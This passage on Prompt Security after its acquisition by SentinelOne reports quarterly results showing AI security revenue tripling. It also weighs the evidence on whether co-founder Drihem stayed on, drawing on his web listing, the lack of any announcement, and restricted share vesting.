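When the sale was announced, Prompt Security told its customers that it was "not going anywhere". A year later, SentinelOne was still selling the product under its old name. In the results for the quarter that ended on 31 July 2026, chief executive Tomer Weingarten called the product the fastest-growing of the company's platform offerings and named Bell Canada as a customer, according to Calcalist's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*.

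Weingarten also said that annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) from AI security had tripled in a year. That figure combines Prompt Security with Purple AI, SentinelOne's AI for investigating attacks, so it does not show how much either product earns. He expected the category to pass $100 million eventually. SentinelOne forecast total revenue of about $1.2 billion for the year.

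### Drihem since the sale

Drihem was chief technology officer when the sale was announced, but his position since then is uncertain. Prompt Security's *About Us* page still listed him as CTO in May 2026, but the page was plainly out of date, so it is weak evidence of his role even then. It did not mention SentinelOne, and it still listed Jump Capital, Hetz Ventures and others as the company's backers eight months after SentinelOne had bought all the shares.

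As of December 2026, no announcement of a new title or a departure for Drihem has surfaced. This is weak evidence that he stayed, because SentinelOne had hardly mentioned him before and might not announce his departure. Its press release and blog post about the purchase name Golan but not Drihem, and its annual report discusses the deal without naming either founder. At the launch of ADR, the company's statements came from Weingarten and Corde.

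The restricted shares are better evidence that he stayed for at least a while. Founders are the most likely to hold them, because they usually own large stakes in a startup and the buyer wants them to keep working. In January 2026, SentinelOne expected to spread the remaining cost of its restricted shares, including those from other acquisitions, over an average of 1.26 more years. A holder who left during 2026 would probably have lost some of these shares.

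But the report does not name the holders, and founders sometimes leave early or negotiate a faster release of their stock. SentinelOne announced in May 2026 that it would cut about 8% of its workforce, and it is not clear whether the cuts affected Prompt Security's team. Drihem probably worked for SentinelOne into 2026, but there is no good evidence of what his role was or whether he is still there.
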